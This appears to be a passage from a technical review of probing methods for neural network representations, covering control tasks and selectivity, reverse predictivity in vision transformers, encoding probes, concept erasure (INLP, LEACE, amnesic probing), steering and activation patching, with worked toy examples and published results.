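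The method had not changed to support this stronger conclusion, and one of Alain and Bengio's results should have made readers cautious. In a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% on the raw pixels to 2% in the later layers. Random weights had made the digits easier to separate, and most of the gain came at the first ReLU.

### Control tasks

A probe with thousands of weights can fit arbitrary labels on its training points. Testing on held-out examples catches this, but can miss a probe that has memorised the label for each word. The same words recur in new text, so a probe that has learned to label "the" as a determiner will be right about "the" in every new sentence, even if the network has computed nothing about grammar.

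Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this memorising a probe could do. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers, for the 45 part-of-speech tags of a standard corpus. For their control task, they gave each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random, drawing common tags more often, and used that tag wherever the word occurred. If "equipment" got the tag for past-tense verbs, that tag was the right answer for it in every sentence. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and remembering its arbitrary tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

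| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes score almost the same on the real task. They differ on the control task, where the probe with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on arbitrary tags as it does on real ones. Much of its 97.3% score on the real task could therefore come from memorising words. Linear probes have this problem too, since even the restricted one got nearly two thirds of the control task right.

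Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, switches off random units during training. It did not reliably help. With dropout, the selectivity of a probe with two hidden layers fell from 4.2 to 3.4. Using far fewer hidden units or a well-chosen penalty on the weights worked better.

The probes also made different mistakes. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the probe with a hidden layer often labeled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe usually labeled it correctly. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the more flexible probe detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately and combined them itself.

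Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second, but selectivity was 26.0 for the first and 31.4 for the second. The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier to recover closer to the input. Probes on an untrained recurrent network running on ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3%, with a selectivity of 20.6. ELMo's second layer was only 0.3 points more accurate than that, but its higher selectivity suggests that training did teach it about parts of speech, because probes on that layer had less help from word identity.

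The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a standard check, but it goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. The control task tests for only one shortcut, memorising words, so a selective probe could still depend on another property that tends to accompany the target. Low selectivity is also ambiguous, because it shows only that the probe could have memorised the answers.

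*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on the control task depends only on the probe. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The control task requires identifying words, which some representations make easier than others. This conflicts with the assumption in Hewitt and Liang's method that a representation contains nothing useful for a random task. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation, as the two layers of ELMo also illustrate.

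Later researchers adapted the control to the shortcut they were worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a language model's written-out reasoning succeed when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position the same. The paper measures performance by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one. At the layers it focuses on, all 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

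For numerical properties, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) replaces the difference in accuracy with 1 − (probe error / control error), where the control error is the average error of ten probes fitted to shuffled values. If a probe for location is off by 300 kilometres on average and the control by 1,200, the result is 0.75.

### How complex a probe may be

Suppose a network receives a photograph of two dice and outputs their total. Its early layers may represent only edges and dots. A probe with several hidden layers and enough training examples could learn to count the dots and add them up, so it would output the total at a layer where the network had not yet computed it. Hewitt and Liang point out that as long as an activation preserves the input, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from it. This is the main argument for linear probes, which can only weight and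 add the values in the activation. Alain and Bengio also had a practical reason for using linear probes, since fitting one cannot get stuck in a false optimum, a guarantee that probes with hidden layers lack.

The argument for more complex probes is that networks may store some information in a form that a weighted sum cannot read. The recurrent network in the previous section reversed sequences perfectly, so its state must have held the first token, but a linear probe often failed to recover it. ELMo may also store some grammatical structure non-linearly. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find, for each word, the word it depends on in the sentence's grammatical tree. A bilinear probe, which combines the two words' activations through a single matrix of weights, was right 89.0% of the time. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3%, but it also scored 93.0% on a control task in which each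 distinct word had a fixed target: itself, the first word or the last word. Its extra 3.3 points over the bilinear probe might therefore reflect either structure stored non-linearly or more memorising. After Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, a probe with two hidden layers was still the most accurate, at 92.8% against 91.0% for the bilinear probe. They concluded that the bilinear probe cannot read some of ELMo's information about trees.

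The right labels can also turn a non-linear problem into a linear one, as happened with a network trained on the board game Othello. A linear probe may therefore fail because the researchers labelled the property differently from how the network represents it.

A non-linear probe tests whether the information is still present in the activation, while a linear probe tests whether a unit in the next layer could compute it with one weighted sum. The linear probe's result is more informative about the network, but a linear probe can still succeed with features that nobody would expect the network to represent.

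### Reading the XOR of unrelated features

In experiments with Meta's language model LLaMA-2-13B, a linear probe recovered a combination of two features that a language model has no obvious reason to compute. The inputs were statements that a city is or is not in some country, each preceded by "Alice:" or "Bob:". One feature was whether the name was Alice, and the other was whether the statement contained "not". Their XOR is true for Alice's statements without "not" and for Bob's with it. A linear probe on the model's activations at the final full stop predicted this XOR on held-out statements with nearly perfect accuracy. The same happened with every other pair of features in those experiments. The effect may vary between models or tasks, since an informal attempt with another model and product reviews got above 90% accuracy on the single features but no more than 75% on their XOR.

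A little algebra shows how this can happen by accident. Let a and b be 1 or 0 for the two features. Any quantity that depends only on them can be written as

g = c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab.

If the network carries a, b and any such g with c₃ different from zero, a weighted sum can recover ab, and therefore XOR, which is a + b − 2ab. So the network only has to compute something in which the two features interact. Suppose one unit carries a at full strength, while another carries it at strength 1 when b is absent and 0.9 when b is present. That difference of 0.1 is enough for a probe to recover XOR, using weights of about 20. These weights multiply any noise by the same factor, but in a large network the probe can reduce the noise by averaging over many such units.

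These accidental features could make a probe fail in new conditions. Suppose researchers train a probe for a on data where b is always 0. In that data, a always equals the XOR of a and b, so the probe will use both features equally if their directions are equally strong. When b is 1 in new data, the two features have opposite values, and the probe's accuracy falls to chance.

Probes often do much better than chance in new conditions, which suggests that XOR directions usually carry less variance than the features they combine. But probes do not transfer reliably. In the LLaMA experiments, a probe trained to detect whether Alice's statements were true also worked on Bob's, but one trained on statements without "not" did worse on statements with it. A probe's accuracy does not measure how much of the activation's variance lies along the direction the probe reads.

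### Random feature maps and three further tests

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) focus their critique on variance. They start by observing that a wide enough layer of random functions can pass a linear probe test, even on new inputs, without having learned anything.

Their argument uses a random feature map made up of d randomly drawn functions of the input, such as cosines of random weighted sums. A sufficiently smooth property of the input can be expressed as an average over all the functions that might have been drawn, each multiplied by a suitable weight. A linear probe on d random features can approximate that average with the functions actually drawn, much as a poll approximates a population. The expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. To keep the total squared error for k properties below ε with probability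 at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ),

where K is the largest value a random function can take and R measures how complicated the properties are for that family of functions. With two properties, K and R both 1, an allowed error of 0.01 and a 5% risk of failure, 4,000 random features are enough. Properties too irregular for the chosen family fall outside the theorem.

Cover's count, in the previous section, concerned arbitrary labels on a fixed set of points. This result covers real properties and unseen inputs, so a held-out test does not guard against it. The usual safeguard is to probe an untrained copy of the network as well. Kutluozen and colleagues add three tests to distinguish a rich random map from what they call a linear world model. By this they mean a network whose activations are a linear function of chosen factors plus a remainder uncorrelated with them, where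 the factors account for most of the variance. The definition does not require the network to use the factors.

Reverse predictivity swaps the probe's inputs and outputs by fitting a regression that predicts the activation from the factors. The reverse R² is the share of the activation's variance that this regression explains. Suppose an activation consists of two factors, each with variance 1, and 1,000 other coordinates unrelated to them, each with variance 0.1. A probe can read both factors exactly, so the ordinary (forward) R² is 1, but the reverse R² is only 2 / (2 + 100), or about 0.02.

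A linear function of a few factors can vary in only a few dimensions, so the reverse R² cannot reach 1 in most networks. For r independent factors, its maximum is the share of the activations' variance in the first r principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Dividing the reverse R² by this maximum makes different networks easier to compare.

Spectral concentration measures how closely those leading directions follow the factors. To compute it, researchers rescale the top r components to equal variance and average the share of each that is a linear function of the factors. In the remaining test, transfer, they fit a probe under one set of conditions and test it under another, such as on drawings of the same scenes in a different style.

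Kutluozen and colleagues checked these tests in a simulation. They picked random points in a square, passed their coordinates through 256 fixed random cosines, and fed the results to a small ReLU network. They left some copies of the network with their random weights and trained others to output the coordinates. Once the layers were about 100 units wide, a linear probe could recover the coordinates almost perfectly from both the untrained and the trained networks.

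With 1,024 units, the trained networks had a forward R² of 1.000 whether or not training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Their reverse R² was 0.9935 with weight decay and 0.7841 without it, compared with about 0.2 in the untrained network. Kutluozen and colleagues expected weight decay to raise the reverse R². Reading the coordinates from a direction with little variance requires large output weights, so penalizing those weights favors networks in which the coordinates account for more of the variance. With weight decay, two directions carried 99.57% of the variance. The network was still far from linear overall, since 2,000 test points fell into nearly 2,000 different regions of the kind that Black and colleagues study.

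The other two tests were less decisive at this width. Transfer from the middle of the square to its edges distinguished trained from untrained networks when the layers were narrow, but untrained networks did nearly as well when the layers were wide. The spectral concentration of the untrained network rose from 0.16 with four units to 0.71 with 1,024.

Kutluozen and colleagues treat the three tests as necessary conditions. A low score rules out a linear world model of the chosen factors, but a high score does not prove that one exists. They also warn that a factor encoded faithfully along a curve scores low. For example, a layer could represent a compass bearing θ as a point on a circle, with activation (cos θ, sin θ). The bearing then determines the activation completely, but a linear function of θ, measured from −180 to 180 degrees, explains only about 30% of the activation's variance. Supplying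 the sine and cosine of the bearing as two factors raises the reverse R² to 1. A feature stored along a direction in which activations vary little also scores low, even if the network depends on it heavily.

### The results for six vision transformers

To apply the tests to real networks, Kutluozen and colleagues generated cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, and used the figures' 12 position coordinates as the factors. They made 10,000 images in an underwater style and 10,000 in a Western style. They then compared six trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with untrained copies. The DINO networks had learned from unlabelled images, DeiT from labelled ones, and CLIP from images paired with text. Each cell in the table gives the trained network's result first and the untrained copy's second.

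| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
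| DINOv2, base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT, base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP, base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Position accounts for roughly seven to eleven times as much of the variance in the trained networks as in networks with random weights, and it is concentrated in the leading directions. The trained networks are still far from linear world models, since at least 74% of their variance is not a linear function of position. Within the DINOv3 family, probes read position somewhat more accurately from the larger networks, but position accounts for less of the variance in those networks, so probe accuracy can rise while the share of variance falls.

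The forward scores depend on the ridge penalty, for the reason given in the worked example. Activations in the untrained networks have 14 to 29 times less total variance than in the trained ones. With the penalty α fixed at 1, the untrained base version of DINOv3 scored 0.33. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation doubled this to 0.66, while the trained network's score barely changed. Comparing the two networks with α fixed at 1 would therefore have greatly exaggerated the effect of training.

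Kutluozen and colleagues consider transfer between styles the strongest sign of learned structure, because trained networks keep their advantage over untrained ones when the style changes. The table supports this for five of the six networks. The exception is CLIP, whose untrained copy transfers almost as well as the trained version. The trained networks' correlations are also modest, and correlation does not measure errors of scale, which can be large enough in a transferred probe's raw predictions to put R² far below zero.

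The controls in the paper's appendix suggest that passing these tests is not enough to show that a network has learned anything. An untrained ResNet-50 had a forward R² of 0.95, slightly better than the trained version's 0.93, though Kutluozen and colleagues leave the untrained network out of their totals because some of its internal settings are hard to initialise fairly. Raw pixels from images shrunk to 32 by 32 had a forward R² of 0.995 and reached 42% of their ceiling for reverse predictivity, a larger share than any network in the table.

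Other image sets confirmed this. On simple images of single shapes, the untrained base version of DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.61, compared with 0.09 after training. The untrained network's activations varied along very few directions, and those mostly followed simple properties such as position and size. In two of six further comparisons, switching between reasonable numerical codes for the same factors changed whether the trained or the untrained network scored higher. On photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, the trained networks reached 28% to 36% of their ceiling and the untrained ones 7% to 11%.

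Kutluozen and colleagues place trained vision networks between a random feature map and a linear world model. They doubt that general-purpose networks should come closer to the linear model, since these networks have much more to represent than the 12 numbers a researcher chose. A low reverse R² is therefore weak evidence that a network does not represent a property. It gives better reason to doubt that the property is one of the main axes along which the network arranges its inputs, which people often assume when a probe succeeds.

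### Predicting activations from features

Neuroscientists have long used regressions both to predict features of a stimulus from brain activity (decoding) and to predict brain activity from those features (encoding). *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) recommended that researchers use both methods with artificial networks, where nearly all probes had been decoders. Reverse predictivity is an encoding method that uses a single set of factors. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) use several sets at once to compare the sets and account for correlations between them.

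Linear probes on wav2vec2, a network trained on recorded speech, identify the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each measured at the best layer for that task. These scores don't show that speaker identity matters more to the representation, because the tasks differ in difficulty and the scores have no common scale.

The researchers' encoding probe is a ridge regression that predicts a layer's activation from all their chosen features together, including acoustic measurements, speech sounds, the speaker, grammatical properties and word vectors. They then remove one set of features, refit the regression and record how much the unexplained variance, 1 − R², increases. If it is 40% with every feature included and 43% without grammar, grammar explains three percentage points of the variance that the other features cannot. Shuffling a set of features instead of removing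 it gave nearly the same results, so the increases do not come just from having fewer inputs.

In the original wav2vec2, acoustic measurements and speech sounds each explained more of the variance in the activations than the speaker's identity did, although the speaker was easier to decode. Shen and colleagues also examined a version trained further to identify speakers. In its top layers, the full set of features explained nearly all the variance, but almost none when speaker identity was left out. A decoding probe could still recover speech sounds from those layers with better than baseline accuracy, even though that information made up only a tiny part of the activation.

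The encoding probe offers another way to address the problem of memorised words. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a grammar probe may be detecting the word itself rather than its grammar. Shen and colleagues included static word vectors among the encoding probe's input features and then removed the grammatical properties. Unexplained variance rose at every layer of two speech networks and of BERT, a language model. The activations therefore contain grammatical information that a linear function of these word vectors does not provide, though a richer description of each word might account for more of it.

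Removing the word vectors had a larger effect than removing grammar, but this comparison is less reliable because the word vectors supplied 100 numbers per word, far more than the grammatical properties did. When Shen and colleagues cut them to 25 numbers for wav2vec2, their contribution fell to about 57% of its original size, and with 10 numbers to about 29%. They put more trust in comparisons of the same features across networks. The method can also understate the contribution of overlapping features, because removing one set has little effect if another carries the same information.

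Encoding and decoding probes both detect statistical associations, which do not establish that a network uses the information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the internal features that a probe weighted most with those that most affected the same model's output, and found that the two sets overlapped only weakly.

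## Interventions that test whether a network uses what a probe finds

A network can carry information that has no effect on its output. Suppose a layer has two units, one for a city's longitude and one for its latitude, and the final unit gives them weights of 1 and 0 to classify the city as east or west. A linear probe would recover latitude from this layer perfectly, but changing the latitude would never change the output, because the final unit multiplies it by zero. The directions in which an activation can move without affecting the next step make up the nullspace of the next set of weights.

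Nullspaces can be large in real networks. Each layer of GPT-2 Small contains an MLP, a block that computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768 before adding the result to the residual stream. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on the rest of the network. A probe fitted to the 3,072 numbers could rely entirely on those dimensions. Researchers test whether a network uses a feature by changing the activation while the network runs and checking whether the output changes as they predicted.

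### Erasing a feature

The most direct test is to delete the feature. If w holds a probe's weights, projection removes the part of an activation h that lies along w:

h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w.

In the toy network from the opening section, w is (1, 2) and Warsaw's activation is (3, 1). Both w·h and w·w equal 5, so the projection subtracts (1, 2) and leaves (2, −1), which makes w·h′ zero. Because w·h′ is zero for every city, the network gives all four a score of −4 and outputs "west".

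A new probe can still find some of the deleted information. After the projection, Lisbon is at (0.4, −0.2), Berlin is at (−0.4, 0.2), and Paris and Warsaw are both at (2, −1). A probe that classifies a city as eastern when the first number is negative gets three of the four right. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore repeats the process. It fits a probe, projects out the directions the probe used, and fits another probe to what remains, until no probe does noticeably better than always predicting the most common label.

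*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repetition with a single formula. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean activation. The reason is that a linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean. For any convex measure of error, its average error on the class is at least the error at that mean, and if the means coincide, the predictor might as well give every input the same answer. The method, also called LEACE, makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average:

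r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the mean activation, W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P projects onto the directions that covary with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For two classes, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·d)] d,

where d is the difference between the class means and w holds the weights of a least-squares probe. LEACE thus reads the feature with a probe but subtracts it along a different direction. Garg and colleagues' example, with "cat" stored along (1, 0) but read by the probe (1, −1), and "happy" stored along (1, 1), shows why this matters. A text with both features at strength 1 has the activation (2, 1). Projecting out the probe's direction gives (1.5, 1.5), which removes "cat" but raises "happy" to 1.5. If the two features are uncorrelated and half the texts are about cats, LEACE gives (1.5, 1), which sets "cat"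 to its average of 0.5 and leaves "happy" at 1.

If texts about cats also tend to be happier, a linear eraser cannot remove information about cats without removing some information about happiness. It makes the average activation the same for texts about cats and other texts, so the average reading for "happy" becomes the same too. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a variant, SPLINCE, that adds a second constraint to preserve the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label.

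According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), the guarantee does not rule out a linear score that tends to rank one group above another, even when their means are equal. Suppose three texts in one group score −1, −1 and 2, and three in another all score 0. Both groups average zero, but a text from the second group outranks one from the first in six of the nine possible pairs, for an AUC of 0.67. The paper also distinguishes equal means over a whole data set from equal means within each category of a task. Two groups of reviews could have the same mean overall but different means among positive reviews, if an opposite difference among negative reviews cancels it out.

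### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT relies on to predict words. They removed a property from BERT's final activations, passed the result to the part of BERT that chooses the word, and measured how much accuracy fell. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%, which is high because the input included the word to be predicted.

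| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
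| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes predicted phrase boundaries well above the baseline, yet erasing that information did not hurt the network's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the effect of removal (less than 0.1 in absolute value). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relation, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a probe can succeed on information that the last step of the network doesn't depend on.

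The large effects are harder to interpret because the more directions were removed for a property, the more accuracy fell, from phrase ends (the fewest) to dependency labels (the most). BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions, the same number as for dependency labels, cut accuracy to 12.3%. Only about five points of the fall for dependency labels are therefore specific to that property. The result for the 12 part-of-speech tags is more convincing, because removing them lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than five. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance.

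In another control, Elazar and colleagues tested whether the erasure had also removed correlated information. They attached the correct label to each erased activation and retrained the final step, which should restore the lost accuracy if the erasure had removed only that property. For the 12 tags, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, slightly above the original level because retraining helps by itself. For dependency labels, it recovered to only 73.8%, so INLP had removed other useful information.

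BERT was trained to predict hidden words, and the results changed somewhat when the experiment also hid the words BERT had to predict. Normal accuracy was then 57.0%. Removing the 12 tags reduced it to 33.3%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell to 4.7% both when dependency labels were removed and when random directions were, which provides no evidence that BERT uses those labels in particular. Removing the 12 tags affected determiners such as "the" much more than nouns, with accuracy falling from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners and from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

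Erasing a property in the middle of a network is less reliable, because later layers can rebuild it from information that a linear method leaves behind. When Elazar and colleagues left the words visible and removed the 12 tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. *LEACE* therefore proposes "concept scrubbing", which erases the property again at every layer.

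### Clamping the sentiment neuron

Researchers can also fix a feature at a chosen value instead of deleting it. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) did this in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, using a recurrent network of 4,096 units. They had trained it on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte of text (roughly one character), without labels showing whether a review was favourable. When they fitted a classifier to the network's activations, they found a single unit that could classify film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, using only a threshold on its value. A classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%.

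They then held this "sentiment neuron" at +1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. At +1 it wrote that a hammock was the "best hammock ever", and at −1 that a package was "a waste of time and money". The negative reviews sometimes included positive sentences, so the unit had strong but incomplete control over sentiment. Holding the unit at an extreme for a whole review may also put the network in a state that ordinary text rarely produces.

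Radford and colleagues inferred that this one unit, the sentiment neuron, contained almost all of the network's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested that by deleting the unit and training a new classifier on the rest. Accuracy fell only from 92.28% to 91.77% on the film reviews, and rose slightly on a set of single sentences. On those sentences, 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than the sentiment neuron. The network's final state was also very sensitive to how a text ended. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every sentence reduced the accuracy of the classifier with all units from 91.8% to 52.2%.

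These experiments show that sentiment information was spread across many units, so a good score from one unit did not mean that the others lacked it. They do not test the clamping result, because the new classifiers are separate from the part of the network that writes text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, still use the unit as an example of a network modelling a writer's state of mind, and call the critics' results unclear. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* found that a single direction mostly captures sentiment in later language models, and that intervening on it affects the output in artificial tasks and real reviews.

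### Steering with a difference of means

Most features don't have their own unit, so researchers usually intervene along a direction. The simplest way to choose one is to run the network on two contrasting sets of inputs, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Steering adds a multiple of this difference to the activation for a new input.

In the toy network, the western cities have an average activation of (1.875, 0.75) and the eastern ones (1.75, 1.5). Subtracting the western average from the eastern one gives (−0.125, 0.75). Adding this difference to Paris's activation of (2.75, 0.5) gives (2.625, 1.25). This raises the score from −0.25 to 1.125 and changes the answer to "east". The longitude that the activation encodes rises from 2.25 to 22.9 degrees, slightly east of Warsaw.

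Adding ten times the difference moves Paris to (1.5, 8) and its longitude to 208.5 degrees, beyond the end of the scale. The toy network still outputs "east" because it uses only the sign of the score. In a deep network, the later layers were not trained on activations so far from normal, so their response may reveal little about ordinary inputs. Smaller steps reduce this problem, as does steering along a curve that follows the activations.

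A difference of means also includes everything else that differs on average between the two sets. If texts about cats are happier than other texts by 0.4 on average, the difference in Garg and colleagues' example is (1, 0) + 0.4 × (1, 1), or (1.4, 0.4). Steering along this vector makes a text happier as well as more about cats. Researchers can reduce the problem by matching the two sets on the other properties they know about, but they can't match them on properties they have overlooked.

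Steering can also erase a feature by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along the steering direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this is a special case of LEACE, and that the two are equivalent when the activations have a mean of zero and vary equally in all directions. Under those conditions, subtraction is the smallest change that removes the feature's covariance with the activations. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so subtraction generally changes them more than necessary.

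### Swapping activations between inputs

Activation patching keeps the inserted values realistic by taking them from another input. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, a researcher runs the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activation of one component. The researcher then runs the network on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the saved one. If the network now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

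A whole component carries many features, so researchers often patch only one direction. If v is an arrow of length 1, the patch

h′ = h + [(v·g) − (v·h)] v

gives the activation h the same position along v as the saved activation g, and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. One way to find v is distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for the direction that changes the output in the desired way when patched.

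The patched activation may be one that no input produces, even though both activations it combines come from real inputs. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have activation (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit doesn't affect the output. The second would affect it if it were nonzero, but it is zero for every input, so they call it dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output.

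Now suppose the saved input is 5 and the current input is 1, and the patch is along the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The current activation (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. But v does not involve the third unit. The patch converts a difference in the first unit, which the network ignores, into activity in the second, which is normally inactive. Someone who saw only the output would wrongly conclude that the network passes its input along v.

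### The dormant pathway in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small when it completed sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The correct answer is Mary, the name that appears once. Earlier research had found that attention heads, which move information between tokens, write into the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads use that signal to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two sets of heads and contributes almost nothing.

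The researchers used DAS to find a direction for this signal in the MLP and another in the residual stream, then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table gives the average reduction in GPT-2's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name. The last column gives the share of patches that changed the model's answer.

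| What the patch replaced | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, direction from DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, direction from DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its nullspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Intervening on one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than intervening on the whole activation, and most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the output. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests, though its nullspace is an approximation. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so the researchers removed the part that does not affect three important later heads.

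An MLP could also contain two real signals that normally cancel, and the patch might disturb only one of them. Makelov and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, but think it is unlikely to be common. They found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests such directions come from linear algebra and not from anything the MLP has learned.

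They found something similar for facts. Patching one direction in an MLP of the larger GPT-2 XL could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the direction's nullspace part. They also showed that such a patch is roughly equivalent to a popular method for editing facts by changing an MLP's weights, so a successful edit doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact.

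### The reply to the subspace illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them had developed, by arguing that the nullspace test would also reject good directions. In the copying network, the third unit clearly carries the input, so its direction (0, 0, 1) ought to pass. But removing the nullspace part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this remainder from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

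That figure depends on using a remainder shorter than 1, whereas the patch formula assumes a vector of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 restores the full output of 5. But the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also gives 5 after rescaling, because its remainder points the same way. The test therefore cannot distinguish the good direction from the misleading one in this network, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the part of the MLP's activation space outside the nullspace has 768 dimensions.

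Wu and colleagues also object to the word "illusion". They argue that patching reveals real facts about how a network responds, and that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their toy network depend on the choice of coordinates, since rotating the hidden layer makes the misleading direction look like the good one. But they think a similar rotation in GPT-2 would give a worse explanation, because it would have to mix the MLP's units with the residual stream. Patching results cannot settle this part of the dispute, because it is about which units an explanation should use.

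The other objection, from Wu and colleagues, is that the effect in the MLP was too weak to count as a discovery because it changed only 4.2% of answers. They note that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of a preference without changing any behaviour. GPT-2's preference was much stronger, with average odds of about 33 to 1 for the correct name. Removing 46.7% of the log-odds lowers those odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. Several components contribute to the signal, so a change of this size in one of them is substantial, even though it rarely changes the answer alone.

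Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the search could have found a direction that simply produces the desired answer. Wu and colleagues recommend fitting on many examples and testing on new ones, as Makelov and colleagues did for the sentences about names. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because every update to a token passes through it, and checking which components write to the direction and which read from it. The two groups agree on the main result for GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found that a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 changed about 70% of answers, compared with 4% for a direction in the MLP.

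Patching can also miss features that a network uses. When Wu and colleagues patched a direction within any single attention head of layer 8, no answers changed, but patching a direction in the heads' combined output changed about 48% of answers. Other components may also take over when a patch disables one.

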